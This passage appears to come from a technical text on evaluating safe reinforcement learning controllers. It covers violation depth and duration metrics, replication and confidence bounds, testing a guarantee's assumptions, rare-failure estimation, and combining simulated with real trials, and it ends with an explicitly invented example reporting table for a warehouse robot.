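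An algorithm that violates a constraint less often than another can still violate it by a larger margin. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a vehicle that must stay within 1.8 metres of the centre of its lane while following a path that swings outside that range. They trained ten policies per algorithm and ran each for 1,000 episodes. CPO kept to the lane in 64.2% of episodes, compared with 30.0% for a Lagrangian method, but its worst excursion was 76.94 metres, compared with 1.03 metres for the Lagrangian method. The Lagrangian method would therefore be less dangerous on a road with a wide hard shoulder, while CPO would probably crash less often if there were a wall at the edge of the lane.

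For safety-critical tasks, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends reporting the worst case and the mean over the worst fraction of episodes. These figures can show how unevenly the cost is spread across episodes. In one experiment in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, CPO had a mean cost of 42.6 on a navigation task with a limit of 25. The mean for the worst half of its episodes was 85.2, exactly twice the overall mean, so the other half must have had no violations.

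The same paper introduces a measure of duration, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). The calculation has four steps:

1. For each training episode, divide the longest unbroken run of violating steps by the length of the episode.
2. For each batch of episodes between two policy updates, keep the largest of these values.
3. Split training into thirds and, within each third, keep the highest tenth of the batch values.
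4. Average them.

Suppose two episodes of 50 steps each contain eight violating steps, so both have a cost of 8. In the first, the eight steps are consecutive, so the longest run of violations divided by the episode length is 8/50 = 0.16. In the second, they form runs of three, three and two, which gives 3/50 = 0.06. If each step were a five-minute glucose reading, the first patient would have had low glucose for 40 minutes straight and the second for at most 15 minutes at a time.

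EMCC can distinguish algorithms that look equally safe by total cost. On a task where an agent moves towards a target inside a forbidden circle, CPO and WCSAC both violated the constraint in 11% of training steps. In the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50. These are averages over only three training runs. The comparison also puts CPO at a disadvantage, because CPO collected ten episodes per batch and WCSAC one, and the largest of ten values tends to be higher than a single value.

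A policy can have a low EMCC and still be unsafe. On an easier version of the task, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC in the last two thirds of training because it crossed the forbidden region by the shortest route, yet its final policies had a mean cost of 9.39 against a limit of 5. EMCC also ignores how deep a violation is, and because it is divided by episode length, it doesn't show how long the violation lasted in real time. A study should therefore also report the longest violation in seconds and the deepest one in physical units.

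### Training and deployment violations

Violations during training and deployment need to be counted separately, because an algorithm can do well on one and badly on the other. In the comparison of CPO and WCSAC, CPO's violations were shorter late in training, but its final policies had a mean cost of 8.28, above the limit of 5, while WCSAC's had a mean cost of 0.01.

Whether violations during training or violations by the final policy matter more depends on where training takes place. Training violations do no damage in a simulator, but on a machine such as Bedei and colleagues' engine they cause wear and can break parts. Zhao and colleagues report both the final policy's cost and the average cost per step during training.

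The cost per episode is less reliable during training because it also falls when episodes get shorter. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a one-legged robot trained with TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode early in training than one trained with SAC-LB. But the TRPO-Lagrangian robot's episodes ended much sooner, and its EMCC was higher, at 0.85 against 0.76.

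Some violations happen between training and deployment. An engineer who tunes SPiDR's penalty by running several policies on a robot should count any violations during those trials, even if the final policy never violates the constraint.

### The unit of replication

Suppose a team trains five policies and runs each for 100 episodes without a violation. If the 500 episodes were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a violation per episode would be about 0.6%. But each block of 100 episodes comes from a single policy, so the strength of the evidence depends on whether the question is about these five policies or about new policies trained the same way.

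| Question | Independent trial | Number of trials | Failure probability still compatible, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does this particular policy fail? | Episode | 100 | 3% |
| Will the next training run produce an unsafe policy? | Training run | 5 | 45% |
| Will the policies fail on a different machine? | Machine | 1 | 95% |

An operator who installs one of the five policies cares mostly about the first question, while a researcher who recommends the algorithm to others is making a claim about the second. For Kwon and colleagues' glucose policies, the important sample size is the number of unseen patients, which was only nine in each age group.

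The truth often lies between five trials and 500. Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two episodes of the same policy. With R policies and m episodes each, the effective number of independent trials for estimating the average failure rate is

R · m / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ).

Five policies with 100 episodes each give an effective sample size of 500 if ρ = 0, about 46 if ρ = 0.1 and five if ρ = 1, where ρ is the correlation between episodes from the same policy.

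The results of Yun and colleagues suggest that ρ can be close to 1. In a second task, a simulated quadrotor had to fly a loop below a ceiling. CPO's policies were safe in 70.0% of 10,000 episodes, but the average was 83.3% when the best and worst policies were excluded. Both figures would result if seven policies were safe in every episode and three in none, and the second average excluded two policies at each end. If so, the 10,000 episodes contain little more information than ten trials. Treating all the episodes as independent gives an upper bound of 30.8% on the failure rate, whereas treating each policy as one trial, with three failures in ten, gives 60.7%.

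Researchers often handle noisy results by averaging only the middle half of the policies, a measure called the interquartile mean. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cites a study of Atari games in which comparing average scores from five runs per task produced a false improvement more than half of the time. The interquartile mean makes such comparisons more stable by ignoring extreme runs, but those runs are the ones that matter for safety. If eight of ten policies are always safe and two always crash, the interquartile mean of the safety rate is 100%. A study can still use the interquartile mean for reward, but for safety it should report the pooled failure rate and the worst policy's result.

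### How many training runs

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how much extra training runs narrow the confidence interval for an algorithm's final score in *CRAX*, a fast simulator for safe reinforcement learning. They trained every algorithm 20 times on eight tasks. The 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the interval from three runs was narrower than the one from 20 because the first three runs happened to score similarly. On the hardest tasks, the interval was still about ±30% with 20 runs because training sometimes failed completely.

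Extra episodes are a poor substitute for extra training runs. If the policies' true mean costs vary with a standard deviation of σ_P and the episodes of one policy with σ_E, the standard error of the overall mean is

√( σ_P²/R + σ_E²/(R · m) ).

With a standard deviation of σ_P = 6 between policies and σ_E = 20 between episodes of the same policy, five policies run for 100 episodes each give a standard error of √(7.2 + 0.8) = 2.8. Running ten times as many episodes per policy lowers it only to 2.7, but training ten policies instead of five lowers it to 2.0.

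Rerunning an experiment with the same random seed may not reproduce its result. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) warns that reruns of its racing task with identical settings can differ substantially. It also notes that its driving tests use the same pool of scenarios as training, so those results don't show how the policies would perform on new roads.

A study with ten or fewer policies can simply report each policy's failure rate. If it uses several test environments, it should also report the failure rate in each one.

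### Exact intervals when some trials fail

The table gives the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure probability at 95% confidence.

| Failures | 10 trials | 20 trials | 50 trials | 100 trials | 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.4% | 21.6% | 9.1% | 4.7% | 0.47% |
| 2 | 50.7% | 28.3% | 12.1% | 6.2% | 0.63% |
| 3 | 60.7% | 34.4% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 0.77% |
| 5 | 77.8% | 45.6% | 19.9% | 10.2% | 1.05% |

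The normal approximation estimates a 95% upper bound on the failure rate by adding 1.645 standard errors to the observed rate, but this bound is too low when counts are small. For one failure in 20 trials, it gives 13.0%, while the exact binomial bound is 21.6%.

These bounds assume independent trials and a number of trials fixed in advance. A team that wants to stop as soon as the result looks good needs an anytime-valid bound like Dejavu's.

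### Testing the assumptions

A test without constraint violations supports a guarantee more strongly if the guarantee's assumptions also held during the test. For a robust controller, the main assumption is usually a bound on disturbances. An engineer can check this bound from the logs by subtracting the model's predicted next state from the measured one at every step and comparing the difference with the bound. Sensor noise inflates these differences, so a small excess needs further investigation before anyone rejects the bound.

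Checking that disturbances stay within the bound can take hundreds of flights. Suppose a flight has 500 steps and the designer wants the disturbances to stay within the bound throughout at least 99% of flights. If steps were independent, the chance of exceeding the bound could be at most 0.002% per step, and showing this would take about 149,000 steps without an exceedance, or 299 flights. But neighbouring steps share the same wind, so they are not independent, and it is safer to count whole flights. A runtime monitor can continue the check after deployment.

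For a safety filter, the log should also include every step at which the filter found no feasible correction, because the proof does not cover what happens after such a step, even if the system stays safe. The share of actions that the filter changed shows how much the policy depends on it.

Switching the filter off in a simulator tests this dependence directly. Yun and colleagues did this with their own method, PS2-RL, whose filter permits an action only if a backup policy could still return the system to a small region where a known controller is safe. In their test, a quadrotor had to follow a loop while staying below a ceiling. With the filter, it was safe in all 10,000 episodes. When they removed the filter after training, no episodes were safe, so the policy had not learned to stay below the ceiling on its own. A policy trained without the filter was also completely safe once they added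 it, but followed the loop 41% to 45% less accurately.

For a robust policy, the engineer should vary the physical parameters both inside and outside the uncertainty set. A failure inside the set means that the optimiser or the program did not achieve what the theorem guarantees. A failure outside it doesn't contradict the theorem, but shows how much margin the designer has if the set is too narrow. Mankowitz and colleagues tested only outside the set, so their tests could not reveal a failure inside it. Tests inside the set should include combinations of extreme values, such as a heavy load on a slippery floor, because two changes that are harmless separately may be dangerous together.

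### Comparing δ with observed failures

Many methods let the designer choose the allowed failure rate δ. Running the method at several values, for example 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, shows whether the measured failure rate changes with δ. If the measured rate is above δ, an assumption is wrong or the program differs from the method the theorem covers. If it is far below δ, the method is more conservative than the designer specified.

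Large values of δ take fewer trials to check. Supporting a claim of 10% takes 29 trials without a failure, while a claim of 1% takes 299. With 100 trials at δ = 10%, a correct method has only a 4% chance of more than 15 failures, so 16 would be reason for concern. But good results at 10% do not guarantee good results at 1%. The rarest failures often have causes that the model leaves out, such as a stuck sensor, and lowering δ does not prevent them.

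The trial must match the probability in the theorem. For SafeOpt, a trial is a complete tuning run, not a single setting.

### Measuring conservatism

Performance lost to caution is easiest to judge against the best result any safe controller could achieve. In the lane-keeping task of Yun and colleagues, the path swings up to 2.5 metres from the centre, but the vehicle may move only 1.8 metres from it. A vehicle that followed the path perfectly wherever it was allowed to would still have a root-mean-square error of about 0.35 metres. The table compares this minimum with the errors of the four methods that had no violations.

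| Method | Tracking error | Error above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL with a learned backup policy | 0.53 m | 0.18 m |
| PS2-RL with a hand-designed backup policy | 0.97 m | 0.62 m |
| High fixed penalty, no guarantee | 1.11 m | 0.76 m |
| Control barrier function | 1.75 m | 1.40 m |

The four methods look identical when compared only on safety. The high penalty was less conservative than the barrier function, although only the barrier function is backed by a theorem. For a real machine, the minimum may be unknown, so the designer has to compare against a controller that runs closer to the limit.

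### Finding and estimating rare failures

Random testing becomes impractical when failures are rare. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. The median failure rate after training was about one fall in 110,000 episodes. A 95% chance of seeing even one fall would require about 330,000 random episodes, more than the training had used.

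Uesato and colleagues found failures faster with adversarial search, which looks for starting conditions likely to cause a failure. They trained a neural network to predict the probability of a fall from the starting pose. Because the final agent fell too rarely to provide training data, the network learned from earlier, weaker versions of the agent. The search then drew many random poses and tested the one with the highest predicted risk. It needed a median of 33 episodes to find a fall, with a reported median speed-up of 3,100 times. On a driving task, the speed-up was 198 times.

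A search of this kind gives the designer a failure to study but does not estimate its probability. Importance sampling does this by testing dangerous conditions more often than they would normally occur and then reducing the weight of each failure accordingly, just as HCPI reweights actions.

Suppose 1% of a robot's starting positions are difficult, and it fails from 1% of those and never from the others. The overall failure probability is 0.01%, so 1,000 random trials would probably contain no failure. If the tester instead starts half of the trials from difficult positions, about five of the 1,000 fail. Difficult positions are 50 times as common in the test as in reality, so each failure counts as 1/50, or 0.02, of a failure. The estimated failure probability is therefore 5 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.01%, which matches the true value.

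Uesato and colleagues used the predicted risk to choose the starting poses, a form of importance sampling. To estimate the humanoid's failure probability to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, they needed 15,000 episodes instead of the 510,000 needed with random testing. They also compared 50 versions of the agent. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The version chosen with importance sampling was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen with random testing.

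The main risk is that the predictor misses a kind of failure. In the example with difficult positions, suppose the robot also fails once in 10,000 trials from the easy ones. The true failure probability is then almost twice as high. But the test includes only about 500 easy starts, so there is a 95% chance that none of them ends in failure and the estimate is about half the true risk. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method is insufficient if the final agent fails in ways that the weaker agents did not.

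Later methods also let an adversary influence what happens during an episode. In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) treat the environment's random events as the moves of an opponent that learns to cause failures, and report needing orders of magnitude fewer samples than other methods. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) uses a similar opponent. All of these methods estimate the probability of failure in a simulator, so any error in the simulator's physics carries over to the estimate.

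### Combining simulated and real trials

A small number of real trials can correct a large number of simulated ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run each real trial a second time in a simulator with the same object and starting position. Their estimate of real performance is

mean simulated score + mean difference between real and simulated scores in the pairs.

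If the policy averages 0.90 in simulation and its real scores average 0.05 lower than the paired simulated scores, the estimate is 0.85. The simulator does not have to be accurate, because subtracting the 0.05 removes its average error.

This narrows the confidence interval only if the simulator predicts individual real trials well enough. If real and simulated scores have the same variance σ² and correlation ρ, their difference has variance 2(1 − ρ)σ², which is smaller than σ² only if ρ is above 0.5. At a lower correlation, real trials alone give a narrower interval.

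Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down. With 60 objects tested both in simulation and on the real robot, plus 700 further simulations, the 90% confidence interval was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. They estimated that matching that width without simulation would have taken over 25% more hardware testing. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.72. For another policy it was 0.59, and the method saved over 20% of the hardware trials. When they left out one difficult starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05, and simulation gave no benefit.

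The gain can be much larger with an accurate simulator. *Sim2Val* (2025) combines real driving logs with simulations of the same drives, and the correlation between them was above 0.9. For the closest distance to other objects at intersections, 138 real samples combined with simulation gave an interval as narrow as 807 real samples alone. The method, known as control variates, multiplies the simulator's correction by a factor fitted to the data, so a poor simulator receives little weight.

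A narrow interval is useful only if it contains the true value at its stated rate. Badithela and colleagues tested this by treating one simulator as the real world and another, with different lighting, as the simulation. They found that intervals based on control variates could become less reliable as they added more simulations. Their own intervals are proven valid for any number of trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same kind of interval for detailed manipulation tasks, and Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, combine the approach with anytime-valid bounds.

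These studies estimate average performance, but the rate of rare violations is harder to estimate. Suppose the real robot and the simulator agree in all 60 pairs that no violation occurred. The two could still disagree in up to 4.9% of trials, so even a million simulations without a violation would not show that the real violation rate is below 1%. Combining real and simulated trials helps more with a continuous measure, such as the closest distance to an obstacle, because every trial provides information.

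### A filled-in reporting table

The controller in this table and all its figures are invented. It drives a warehouse robot that must stay at least 20 centimetres from every obstacle. Its guarantee is a chance constraint with δ = 5% per delivery, provided that the load is at most 20 kg and the robot can brake at 2 m/s² or more. Each delivery takes 60 seconds, and the controller sends ten commands per second.

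| Item | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Training violations, real robot | None, because all training took place in a simulator |
| Training violations, simulator | 4% of steps in the first third, 0.3% in the last; EMCC 0.31 and 0.04 |
| Simulated test | 20 policies, 500 deliveries each |
| Unsafe deliveries, simulator | 2.1% overall; 0.2% to 11.4% for individual policies |
| Policies with a failure rate above 5% | 2 of 20; upper bound 28.3% |
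| Real test | 1 policy, 10 deliveries on each of 10 days |
| Unsafe deliveries, real robot | 3 of 100; upper bound 7.6% if deliveries are independent |
| Days with a violation | 1 of 10; upper bound 39.4% |
| Depth and duration, real robot | At most 4 cm inside the limit, for at most 0.6 seconds |
| Weakest braking measured | 1.7 m/s² on the day with the violations; at least 2.2 m/s² on the others |
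| Filter activity, real robot | Changed 6.2% of commands; no feasible correction for 9 of 60,000 |
| Filter switched off, simulator | 38% of deliveries unsafe |
| Load sweep, simulator | At most 4.1% unsafe up to 20 kg; 6% at 25 kg; 17% at 30 kg |
| Failure rate at δ = 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, simulator | 1.4%, 2.1%, 3.0% and 4.4% |
| Collisions with a shelf, importance sampling in simulator | About 1 in 30,000 deliveries |
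| Mean closest distance, real robot | 35 cm; interval 33–37 cm from real trials alone, 33.7–36.3 cm with simulation |
| Deliveries per hour, simulator | 52, compared with 57 for a planner that knows the load and braking exactly |

The three real violations happened on the one day when the brakes were weaker than assumed, so they do not contradict the guarantee. They show that the assumption is wrong for this warehouse, perhaps because of dust on the floor. The designer could lower the assumed braking to 1.5 m/s² and accept fewer deliveries per hour. The revised controller would need a new test, spread over many days and floor conditions. If the deliveries were independent and the team fixed their number in advance, 59 deliveries without a violation would support the 5% claim, as would 93 with one violation or 153 with three.
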